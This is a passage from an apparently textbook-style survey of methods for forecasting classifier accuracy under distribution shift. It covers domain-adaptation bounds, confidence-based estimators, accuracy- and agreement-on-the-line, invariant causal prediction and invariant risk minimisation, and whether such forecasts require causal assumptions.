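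With real images, the distance is often so large that the bound is useless. For example, the error rates of Zech and colleagues' hospital detector on the two hospital systems total less than 0.1%. The distance between the two distributions is therefore at least 0.999, and the bound allows the error to rise by 99.9 percentage points. Most of that distance comes from details, such as metal tokens, that may matter little to a particular pneumonia detector.

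Shai Ben-David and colleagues found a bound that counts only the differences that matter to the class H of rules under consideration. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the errors of a rule h on the source and target distributions (the old and new sites), and let ε_S(h, h′) and ε_T(h, h′) be the rates at which two rules disagree there. Then for every h in H

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \max_{h', h'' \in H} |\varepsilon_T(h', h'') - \varepsilon_S(h', h'')| + \lambda,$$

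where λ is the lowest total of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves. To prove it, call that rule h\*. If h is wrong on a target case, then either h disagrees with h\* or h\* is wrong too. The rate at which h and h\* disagree on the target can exceed their rate on the source by at most the middle term. On the source they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Adding up these errors gives the bound.

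The middle term needs no labels, since it depends only on how often two rules disagree. But λ includes an error on the target, so computing it requires target labels. Suppose H contains four rules for the shadow example: follow the shadow, do the reverse, always answer "ill" and always answer "healthy". The middle term is 0.24, and λ is 0.43 under covariate shift and 0.32 under label shift. The bounds on the error are therefore 87% and 76%, far above the true errors of 23% and 12%.

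*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Tyler Lu, Teresa Luu and Dávid Pál, 2010) studies learners that receive labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It considers three assumptions: the two input distributions are similar, some rule in the class has a low error on both, and the shift is a covariate shift. If either of the first two is missing, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee successful learning. Covariate shift is a weaker assumption than the shadow example suggests, because that example has only two possible inputs and the old data contain plenty of both. A new tissue image will almost never match an old one exactly, so knowing that the label probabilities for that exact image have not changed helps little unless similar images also have similar labels.

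### Reading accuracy from confidence

A classifier usually gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. The highest score is its confidence. If a network's confidence matched its accuracy on every distribution, its average confidence on the new images would be a good estimate of its accuracy there. But a close match on one distribution usually doesn't hold on another.

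Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold using labelled data from the old site that the network did not train on. If the network gets 20% of these images wrong, the method chooses the threshold so that 20% of them have a confidence below it. If 27% of the images from the new site fall below the same threshold, the method estimates the network's accuracy there as 73%. A variant replaces confidence with a score based on how evenly the network spreads its probability over all the labels.

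The figures below are for this variant and are in percentage points of accuracy. Both methods first rescaled the network's confidence on the old data. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and FMoW is a set of satellite images. The BREEDS datasets group ImageNet's categories into broader classes, so a test can use kinds of object that did not appear in training.

| New data | Mean error of average confidence | Mean error of thresholded confidence |
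|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shift | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| FMoW, natural shift | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| BREEDS Living-17, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| BREEDS Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The method assumes that the share of cases below the threshold will keep matching the share of errors. Garg and colleagues proved that this holds in a toy model with one reliable feature and one unreliable one. In one such model, the reliable feature always points to the correct label, with a strength spread evenly between 1 and 9. The unreliable feature is a mark on the image that adds 3 in favour of the correct label in most cases and 3 against it in the rest. The classifier adds the two features together, and its confidence depends on how far the total is from zero.

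When the mark is misleading, the classifier is wrong if the strength is below 3, which happens a quarter of the time. If the threshold is set at a total of 1 in either direction, cases with a misleading mark fall below it when the strength is between 2 and 4, which also happens a quarter of the time. Cases with a helpful mark never fall below it, because their total is at least 4. The estimated error therefore equals the true error however often the mark misleads. If misleading marks go from 10% of cases to 60%, both errors rise from 2.5% to 15%.

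The forecaster doesn't need to know which feature is reliable, but the method works only if the shift leaves that feature unchanged. If that feature's strength at the new site is only between 1 and 3, the classifier is wrong in every misleading case, but only half of these cases fall below the threshold. The method then estimates the error at half its true value, and the forecaster can't detect this directly from the unlabelled images.

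### A critic that disagrees

Underestimating error is often worse than overestimating it, and average confidence and its relatives usually underestimate it. In 2023 Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg proposed a more cautious method called disagreement discrepancy, or Dis². It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on the old data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. If the critic can manage both, then the old data leave a lot of room for error at the new site. Write Δ for the critic's rate of disagreement on the new data minus its rate on the old data. With n_S old examples and n_T new ones, the bound is

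$$\varepsilon_T \;\le\; \varepsilon_S + \Delta + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4 n_T)\,\ln(1/\delta)}{2\, n_S\, n_T}},$$

and if the assumptions hold it is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The last term allows for chance variation in the samples. With 5,000 examples from each site and δ = 0.01, it comes to about 4.8 percentage points.

The bound assumes that the true labels do not differ from the classifier's answers more adversarially than the critic does, which is plausible because real labels are not chosen to defeat a particular network. It also assumes that a single labelling rule is correct at both sites, which removes Ben-David's λ. A hospital that counts a mere mention of pneumonia as a positive case, as Mount Sinai did, would violate this second assumption.

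The critic is trained to agree with the classifier on old inputs and disagree on new ones, so its training objectives conflict where old and new inputs look alike. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) reduces this conflict by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new, then giving less weight to the critic's disagreement on new inputs that look old. This adds the assumption that, in the region of overlap, the original classifier makes no more errors on new data than on old.

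Mishra and Liu report separate results for networks with domain-adversarial training, which trains a network to represent old and new inputs similarly. On the other networks they tested, the average error was 15.3 points for Dis² and 11.9 points for their refinement of it, both computed from the networks' final scores. The predicted accuracy was a valid lower bound in 99% of cases for Dis² and 93% for the refinement. Thresholded confidence had an average error of 6.6 points, but it overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases. A manager who will stop using a network if its accuracy may be below 80% would therefore do better with Dis² or the refinement, despite their larger average errors.

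Both bounds were less reliable for the networks with domain-adversarial training, where Dis² was valid in only 75% of cases and the refinement in 73%. Mishra and Liu point out that such training can discard information about the new inputs, which makes the overlap look large even though the classifier makes many errors.

### Accuracy on the line

John Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line*, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the old distribution against its accuracy on a new one, and in many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one of the new test sets came from other researchers who had repeated the original collection procedure. A line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models on that set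 (R² = 0.995). On satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. Training a model for longer or on more data from the old distribution only moved it along the line.

The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a by Φ⁻¹(a), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability a. Figures for the re-collected CIFAR-10 set in Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give

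$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = 0.842 \; \Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) - 0.216.$$

A model that was right on 95% of the old photographs should then be right on about 88% of the new ones. This forecast is precise despite the seven-point drop, whereas the classical bounds allow a precise forecast only if the two accuracies are nearly equal.

But drawing the line requires labelled data from the new site. After testing a few models on that data, researchers can use the line to predict how another model will do at that site, but not how the present model will do at a site without labelled data.

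Miller and colleagues also proved that lines can arise in a simple setting. The two classes are spherical clouds of points in d dimensions with standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies the class centres by α, displaces them by β in a random direction and multiplies the spread by γ. For any linear classifier chosen independently of that direction, the probit accuracies lie close to a line of slope α/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation is at most

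$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

If σ = γ = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.43 in 10 dimensions and 0.004 in 100,000. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses, so the displacement hardly affects the classifier. The theorem doesn't require knowing which features are causal, but it assumes that the shift is independent of what the model has learned. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the line can disappear.

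The line can also depend on what data a model was trained on. When Miller and colleagues applied models trained only on ImageNet to CIFAR-10, the models followed a different line, on which old and new accuracy were closer together. On wildlife-camera photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, even after fine-tuning. A line fitted to one family of models may therefore be wrong for another.

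### Agreement between networks

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line relating accuracy on old data to accuracy on new data without labels for the new data. They counted how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on each dataset. When accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. They therefore fit a line to the agreement rates, checked that it fit well, and used it to estimate a network's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data. On datasets where agreement followed a line, the average error was at most two percentage points.

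For the re-collected CIFAR-10 set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with an old accuracy of 95%, it gives a new accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 87.9% from the accuracy line. The gap is larger for CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection, where the agreement line gives about 88% and the accuracy line 84%. CIFAR-10.2 was the only one of six datasets with strong lines where the difference in slope was statistically significant.

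It is not obvious why this works. Two networks can agree because they make the same mistake, and the match between the two lines appeared only for neural networks, not for methods such as random forests. Baek and colleagues suggest checking whether accuracy falls on a line by checking how well a line fits agreement. This check has worked on datasets with known labels, but it cannot work for every shift. If a new hospital defined pneumonia differently, the networks would agree exactly as often as before, but their accuracy would change.

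### Where the lines break

The lymph-node images are a clear exception. Among models that were 95% accurate at the old hospitals, Miller and colleagues found accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. Agreement also failed to follow a line there (R² = 0.23), so Baek and colleagues' check would have given a warning. Another exception was CIFAR-10 with independent random noise added to each pixel (R² = 0.44). When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Miller and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of difference, although they do not claim it explains every exception.

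Models that are more accurate on the old distribution can even be less accurate on the new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues found this pattern in several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They point out that it is easy to miss, because researchers often keep only the models that do best on the old distribution. If the best models for the new distribution do slightly worse on the old one, researchers discard them before testing them on the new one.

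*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one way to produce such a reversal, which requires wrong labels in the training data and many nuisance features, meaning features irrelevant to the correct answer. On a set of coloured handwritten digits, accuracy on the old and new distributions rose and fell together when few labels were wrong, but the relation became negative when many were. The same happened with satellite images when researchers added label noise. If they stopped training before the network had fitted all the wrong labels, the relation stayed positive. This suggests that the reversal comes from memorising wrong labels, which requires the network to use incidental details of each image. The paper's published version reports that larger datasets do not remove the effect and may make it worse.

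Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks don't contain shifts that would expose spurious correlations, which help on the old distribution and hurt on the new one. If they are right, the lines that many people took as evidence that such correlations are rare in practice may only reflect the choice of benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. One such condition, given in Salaudeen's earlier paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that a non-causal correlation with the label reverses on the new distribution or becomes much weaker relative to the noise. In the 2025 paper's audit of the leading datasets, most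 still showed a line.

The argument is convincing about what the benchmarks can test. A model that relies on hospital markings will look robust if the markings keep their meaning in the test data. But the argument doesn't show how common harmful reversals are outside the benchmarks, which may lack them because they are rare or because researchers failed to include them.

Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some groups of cases falls. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 70% to 90% on three-fifths of the new cases and lowers it from 80% to 70% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 82%, so the two models appear to follow the usual trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets and found groups, sometimes more than half of a test set, in which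 higher accuracy on the old distribution went with lower accuracy on the new one. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes one example, in which chest X-ray models that were better overall were worse for patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. A search through many groups is bound to turn up some reversals by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the cases in a group have something recognisable in common.

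### From past shifts to a new one

To use any of these regularities at a new site, a forecaster has to assume that the new shift is like the earlier ones. Researchers chose the benchmarks because the data were available and the labels were known, so the earlier shifts are not a random sample of those people will meet in future. If they were, standard statistics would justify a statement such as "the estimate is usually within two points". In Baek and colleagues' study, six of the eight main datasets had strong lines, but five of those six were re-collected test sets or artificial corruptions. Of the three shifts that came from actual use (satellite images, wildlife cameras and tissue slides), only the satellite images had a strong line.

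The regularities are therefore good evidence about repeats of familiar shifts, such as a newly collected set of the same kind of photographs, but weak evidence about a new hospital with its own equipment and definitions. If forecasters knew why a regularity holds, they could check whether the reason still applies at the new hospital. One way to look for such reasons is to search for relations that stay the same across several environments.

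A few labels from the new site can be more useful than all of these methods. If a network is right about 80% of the time, labelling 100 randomly chosen cases measures its accuracy to within about eight percentage points, and labelling 400 measures it to within about four, whatever the shift. In the shadow example, even 50 labels would usually be enough to choose between the two assumptions, because about 33 of the 50 patients would be ill under covariate shift and about 45 under label shift. However, there are no labels yet for next year's patients, or for cases where a wrong answer would be discovered only through the harm it caused.

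## Coloured digits and relations that stay the same

A relation between input and label that has held at every hospital so far may be more likely to hold at the next one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a network can find such relations, using Coloured MNIST, a small dataset made from the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The task is to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so someone who read every digit correctly would be right 75% of the time.

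They then coloured each digit red or green. In the training data, red usually went with the label "high" and green with "low". The colour matched the label on 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but on only 10% in the test environment.

### Why ordinary training picks the colour

Ordinary training pools the data from all environments and minimises the average error, a method known as empirical risk minimisation. If the two training environments are the same size, colour matches the label on 85% of the pooled images, while shape matches it on 75%.

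The most accurate rule for the pooled data follows colour every time, even when shape disagrees. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the label it points to, and colour gives odds of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. Their errors are independent, so when they disagree the odds are 5.7/3, or about 1.9 to 1, in favour of colour. The rule is right on 85% of training images and 10% of test images.

The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained came close to this calculation:

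| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal rule that uses shape alone | 75% | 75% |

(The 87.4% is higher than any rule could expect on new images from the same environments, so the network had probably memorised some of the flipped labels.)

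Someone who knew that only the colouring would change could have forecast the greyscale network's test accuracy to within about half a point. The forecast depends on the relation between shape and label staying the same. If 40% of the test labels had been flipped instead of 25%, even the ideal rule would have been right only 60% of the time.

To build the greyscale network, somebody had to decide in advance that colour was unreliable. The training data contain evidence of this, but only if the data from the two environments are kept separate. Colour matches the label in 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape matches it in 75% of examples in both.

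### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, had already turned this kind of clue into a statistical procedure. It applies to a target Y and a list of measured variables, with data from at least two environments. Suppose we know all the direct causes of Y. If something changes elsewhere in the system, the distribution of Y given those causes stays the same. The set of direct causes, which they call S\*, should therefore pass a test for invariance. The procedure has three steps:

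1. List every subset of the variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, regress Y on its variables and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment. Reject the subset if they differ significantly at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every subset that survived.

Write Ŝ for the reported set. The guarantee is

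$$\Pr[\hat S \subseteq S^*] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

so with α = 5% there is at least a 95% chance that every reported variable is a direct cause. The proof is short. The test rejects S\* with probability at most α. Whenever S\* survives, the variables common to all the surviving subsets must lie inside it. Only the test of S\* matters for this argument, so the guarantee needs no correction for the number of subsets.

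We can try the procedure on Arjovsky's earlier example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂ with a strength β of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With unlimited data, the regressions are as follows.

| Subset | Prediction of Y when β = 10 | Prediction of Y when β = 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, with error variance 2 | 0, with error variance 2 | Survives |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | Survives |
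| X₂ | 0.0995 X₂ | 0.0499 X₂ | Rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.0099 X₁ + 0.0990 X₂ | 0.0025 X₁ + 0.0499 X₂ | Rejected |

The empty subset survives, so no variable belongs to every surviving subset and the procedure reports nothing. The two environments differ only in an effect of Y, which is enough to rule out X₂ as a cause but not to establish that X₁ is one. If we add a third environment in which the variance of X₁ is 4 instead of 1, the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5 there, which eliminates the empty subset. Only X₁ is left, and the procedure reports it.

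The user doesn't need to know which variables the environments changed, but the guarantee holds only under certain conditions. The environments must not change how Y arises from its causes. Mount Sinai's looser definition of pneumonia would violate this condition. In the basic version, no unmeasured variable may influence both Y and its causes, although Peters and colleagues extend the method to some such cases. The tests they work out in detail also assume linear relations and Gaussian noise.

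For linear Gaussian systems, they prove that the procedure can find all the direct causes if, for each variable other than Y, there is an environment in which that variable alone was fixed at a value other than its usual mean. A single extra environment is also enough if it randomly rescales the noise in all these variables at once. With less variety, the procedure may find only some of the causes. The relation between Y and an incomplete set of its causes can change from one environment to another, so a forecaster has to be careful when relying on it.

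### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction is not practical for images. The number of subsets of variables to test doubles with each added variable and passes a million at 20 variables, while an image has thousands of pixels. Single pixels are also poor candidates for causes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a network to compute its own features.

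Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an image into a representation, and w the classifier that turns the representation into an answer. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible for this representation in every environment. Suppose Φ outputs +1 for red and −1 for green, and w multiplies this number to give the log-odds of "high". The best w is ln 4, or 1.39, in the first training environment and ln 9, or 2.20, in the second, so no single w is best in both and the constraint excludes colour. If Φ instead outputs +1 for high digits and −1 for low ones, the best w is ln 3, or 1.10, in both environments, so the constraint allows shape.

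The exact problem is very hard to solve, because every candidate Φ requires a further minimisation in each environment. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at 1 and add a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The penalty measures how quickly the loss in each environment would change if we rescaled the network's output slightly. It is zero when no small rescaling would reduce the loss in any environment. The number λ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance. On the coloured digits, the resulting network still relied partly on colour, so it did worse than the greyscale network.

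The practical version can also miss the invariance it is supposed to find. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that this method can do worse than ordinary training even when the data contain a natural invariance, and that it is sensitive to finite sampling.

### How many environments are enough

Two environments were enough for the coloured digits because only one feature was unreliable. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model with many such features. The label is +1 or −1, and two groups of features depend on it, called invariant and environmental. Given the label, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, while the means of the environmental features differ between environments. The network receives a mixture of the two groups.

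If the mixture is linear and there are more training environments than environmental features, IRM finds the best rule based on the invariant features, except in degenerate cases. With fewer environments, if their averages are linearly independent, some rule that also uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss, so IRM does not select the invariant rule.

For example, suppose the stain affects two measurements, both with variance 1, and there are two training hospitals. On tumour images the measurements average 1 and 2 at the first hospital, and 2 and 1 at the second. On healthy images the averages have the opposite signs. Each measurement on its own has a different relation to the label at each hospital, but their sum averages 3 on tumour images and −3 on healthy ones at both. The sum appears invariant and improves accuracy, so IRM will use it. At a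 new hospital where the measurements average −1 and −2 on tumour images, the sum would wrongly suggest that those images are healthy. A third training hospital with averages of 3 and 1 on tumour images would have shown that the sum is not invariant, since it would average 4 there.

Real images probably have far more environmental features than there are hospitals from which anyone can collect training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few environments, a rule that uses only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best invariant rule on the training data.

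The result for nonlinear mixtures is worse. It relies on a representation that keeps only the invariant features for images close to those of the training environments, and keeps all the features everywhere else. The resulting network is identical to the ideal invariant rule on almost all the training data, so its penalty is tiny. With 1,000 environmental features, the construction can be set so that the exceptions are rarer than one in 37 trillion training images. Suppose there are ten training hospitals and a new one whose class averages are about four times as far from theirs as a typical training image is from its own average. On more than 99.9% of the new hospital's images, the network gives the same answers as ordinary training. If the environmental features also reverse strongly enough, the network is wrong on more than 97% of those images.

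As with the sine and the polynomial, two rules agree wherever there are data and differ elsewhere. The theorem shows that such a network exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that training would produce one. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour at a distant hospital. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds if the training environments roughly cover the range of possible ones, but ordinary training could then be expected to work just as well.

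### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks and gave every method the same architecture and the same number of attempts at finding good settings. Each dataset had several environments, and they held out each one in turn for testing.

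Settings such as λ have a large effect, and there is no neutral way to choose them. The researchers tried choosing them by accuracy on three kinds of data: held-out data from the training environments, a training environment left out of training, and labelled data from the test environment. The Coloured MNIST figures below are averages over the three possible test environments, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

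| Data used to choose settings | Coloured MNIST, ordinary | Coloured MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One training environment left out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage on the coloured digits only when the researchers chose the settings with labelled test data. Anyone with those labels can measure accuracy directly and has less need of a method that works without them. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, ordinary training led by about 1.8 points on average.

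*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a similar result from a smaller test with other coloured digits. The data were split into environments in two ways, and IRM did no better than ordinary training with either split, while a greyscale network worked perfectly.

These comparisons leave open whether invariance helps under the kind of shift it is meant for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all their datasets except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably carries little information about how images relate to labels. Salaudeen and colleagues' objection to current benchmarks therefore applies here too. A method gains no advantage from ignoring correlations that might reverse when it is tested on a dataset where none do. The comparisons are still a reason not to use IRM by default, particularly as nobody can tune it properly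 without knowing something about the test environment.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) repeats that ordinary training is hard to beat, and cites similar findings on the WILDS benchmark and in federated learning, where several sites train a shared model without pooling their data. Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that invariance methods were designed mainly for classifying images and tabular data, and they try to adapt these methods to language models.

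*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) presents a method that chooses among three kinds of invariance instead of assuming one. The paper reports that it beats methods with a fixed invariance on Coloured MNIST and has the best accuracy so far on three of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's datasets. If the paper is right, earlier methods had trouble partly because they enforced the wrong invariance. However, the method's guarantees assume that one of three causal structures is correct and that the training environments are varied enough to tell them apart.

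### The case for the strong claim

The strong claim is that any forecast under shift requires an assumption about which features are causal. The theoretical case for it starts from Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions, which Fokoué (2026) summarises in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. Questions at the first level are about what we should expect of Y when we observe X. Those at the second are about what would happen to Y if we set X ourselves, and those at the third are about what would have happened in a particular case if X had been different.

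Data from the first level generally aren't enough to answer questions from the second. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal frequency and agree in 90% of cases. The data look the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X. But if somebody sets X to 1 in every case, Y will be 1 in 90% of cases when X causes Y and in 50% when Y causes X. In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem: for almost every structural causal model, data from one level aren't enough to answer every question at the next.

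A shift often comes from an intervention, such as a hospital replacing its scanner. Forecasting the result then looks like a second-level question, which we can't answer from observations alone.

Pearl and Bareinboim's work on transportability asks when a finding from one population can be carried over to another. The researcher draws a causal diagram and marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. An algorithm then either gives a formula for the quantity in the new population or reports that none exists. Suppose a treatment cures 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones in a trial where half the patients are young. The overall rate is 60%. If the diagram says that the populations differ only in age, and a quarter of the new patients are young, the formula gives

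$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5.$$

When the algorithm finds no formula, two models fit the diagram and all the available data but give different answers. The diagram is therefore essential. But this proves only that data and a diagram are sometimes sufficient and sometimes not, rather than that an assumption has to take the form of a diagram. The hierarchy theorem falls short of the strong claim in the same way, because it shows that second-level questions need further assumptions but not that those assumptions must identify causes.

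Fokoué goes further, with a theorem that he describes as a causal analogue of the no-free-lunch theorem. By this theorem, a predictor that uses any "spurious" feature has a higher worst-case error than one that uses only causal features. He concludes in his abstract that any algorithm with guarantees under shift must implicitly encode causal structure.

The theorem doesn't establish this, because it assumes that a structural causal model generates the data in every environment. In the proof, a spurious feature is one whose relation to the label changes in some environment, and Fokoué argues that a feature whose relation never changed would be "invariant and hence causal". The conclusion that only causal features are safe then follows largely from the definition. The theorem also concerns which predictor does best in the worst case, whereas a forecaster may want to know how a bad predictor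 will do. A rule that predicts the label from a digit's colour is right exactly as often as colour and label match. Anyone who knows that they will match 10% of the time can forecast an accuracy of 10% without knowing which causes the other.

### The case against it

The total-variation bound from the previous section is already a counterexample, since it names no feature at all.

Some forecasts depend on a particular relation between features and label staying the same, but the features need not cause the label. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the label produces the invariant features, as a disease produces symptoms. They add that the causal arrow could point the other way, since the two versions are "a priori indistinguishable". In both versions, the best invariant rule calculates the log-odds of the label as a sum of the invariant features with fixed weights, plus a constant that depends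 on how common each label is. A forecaster needs to know that these features keep their relation to the label, but not whether the features cause the label or the label causes them.

The direction can matter if something else changes. For instance, the constant in the rule becomes wrong under label shift. According to Behnam and Wang, different causal structures require different invariances. If the label produces the features, the distribution of the features given the label should be the same everywhere. If the features help to produce the label, the distribution of the label given the features should be the same everywhere. Enforcing the first invariance when the second is correct can make a network discard the information it needs.

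Researchers disagree about the direction of causation even for familiar tasks. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imaginary conversation between two students. One reports the view that a handwritten digit's label causes the image, because the writer had a number in mind before drawing it. The other replies that people usually choose the label by looking at the finished image, so the image causes the label. The greyscale network's accuracy doesn't depend on which view is right.

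Some useful regularities have no obvious causal direction. For a gas, pressure times volume is proportional to the amount of gas times its temperature. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that it is hard to say what causes what in this law, although it holds across a wide range of experimental conditions. An engineer can use it to predict the pressure at an untested temperature, provided the gas stays within the range where the law holds.

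### Are these assumptions causal in disguise?

A defender of the strong claim can reply that all these assumptions are ultimately about causes, and that an assumption without a causal explanation would be a guess. For example, we expect symptoms to keep their relation to a disease because we think a biological mechanism connects them, and we expect the next hospital to differ only slightly from the last ten because similar suppliers, training and regulations shaped them all.

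Similarity among ten hospitals is weak evidence about an eleventh that somebody chose for being unusual, and knowing why the first ten were similar would help to show this. But a reason for believing an assumption is different from the assumption itself. The bound on accuracy follows from the size of the shift, whatever the reason for expecting a small one. If the next shift comes from the same population as past shifts, a forecaster could also rely on a random sample of those shifts without identifying a causal feature.

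The defender could instead define causal features as those whose relation to the label stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues come close to this when they treat invariance as the main feature of causation. The strong claim then becomes that a forecaster must assume some relation is stable. This is much easier to accept, but it no longer requires the forecaster to know whether a disease produces a shadow or the shadow produces the diagnosis. It is still too strong, because a forecaster can assume a limit on the total shift without assuming that any particular relation stays exactly the same.

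The strong claim is therefore false as stated, but assumptions that don't specify a stable relation can give loose bounds. For the coloured digits, the total variation distance between the pooled training data and the test data is 0.75, so accuracy can fall by at most 75 percentage points. The rule that follows colour could therefore fall from 85% accuracy to 10%, and it does. The rule that follows shape could fall from 75% to zero, but it stays at 75%. A forecaster who assumes that shape keeps its relation to the label predicts the 75% exactly.

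Any forecast of correctness under shift must assume that something stays fixed or changes only within limits, and data from the old distribution can't establish that assumption. If the shift can change some relations without limit, the forecaster must also know which relation is stable and use a rule that depends only on that relation. When the only stable relation is the one between the label and its direct causes, as in Arjovsky's example, the forecaster must know those causes. For other shifts, the stable relation may involve an effect of the label, or may be a law that doesn't distinguish cause from effect.

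## Recovering hidden causes from raw observations

A forecaster needs variables for shape and colour before assuming that shape keeps its relation to the label while colour does not. Invariant causal prediction starts from a list of such variables, but an image network receives only pixels, and a language model receives only text. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) distinguishes causal discovery, which looks for causal relations among given variables, from causal representation learning, which must also find the variables.

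Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe the problem with an equation of this form:

$$X = g(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$$

Here X is the observation, such as an image, and the Z's are a small number of hidden factors that affect one another according to a structural causal model. The mixing function g turns the factors into pixels. The aim is to recover the factors and the causal arrows between them from X. In one of the paper's illustrations, a moving finger makes an object fall. Many pixels change, but the change is simple to describe by the positions of the finger and the object.

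### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

Suppose two factors determine every tissue image: z₁ is how densely the cells are packed, and z₂ is how dark the stain is. Both have a standard normal distribution, and they are independent. Now define two other quantities:

$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This rotates the factors by 45 degrees. A plot of two independent standard normal variables is a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation, so w₁ and w₂ are also independent and standard normal. Since z₁ and z₂ can be calculated from w₁ and w₂, the factors behind the images could equally well be w₁ and w₂. Both accounts give every possible image the same probability, so we can't tell which is right from unlabelled images, however many we have.

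If a new laboratory's stain is darker by three standard deviations, z₂ rises by 3 and z₁ stays the same, but w₁ falls by 2.1 and w₂ rises by 2.1. A tumour detector that used w₂ as its measure of cell density would therefore overestimate cell density in tissue with the darker stain.

The normal distribution is a special case. If the factors were uniform, their plot would be a square, and a 45-degree rotation would turn it into a diamond. When the mixing is linear and at most one factor is normal, the factors' independence is enough to recover them up to order and scale. This is the basis of independent component analysis, which Pierre Comon formalized in 1994.

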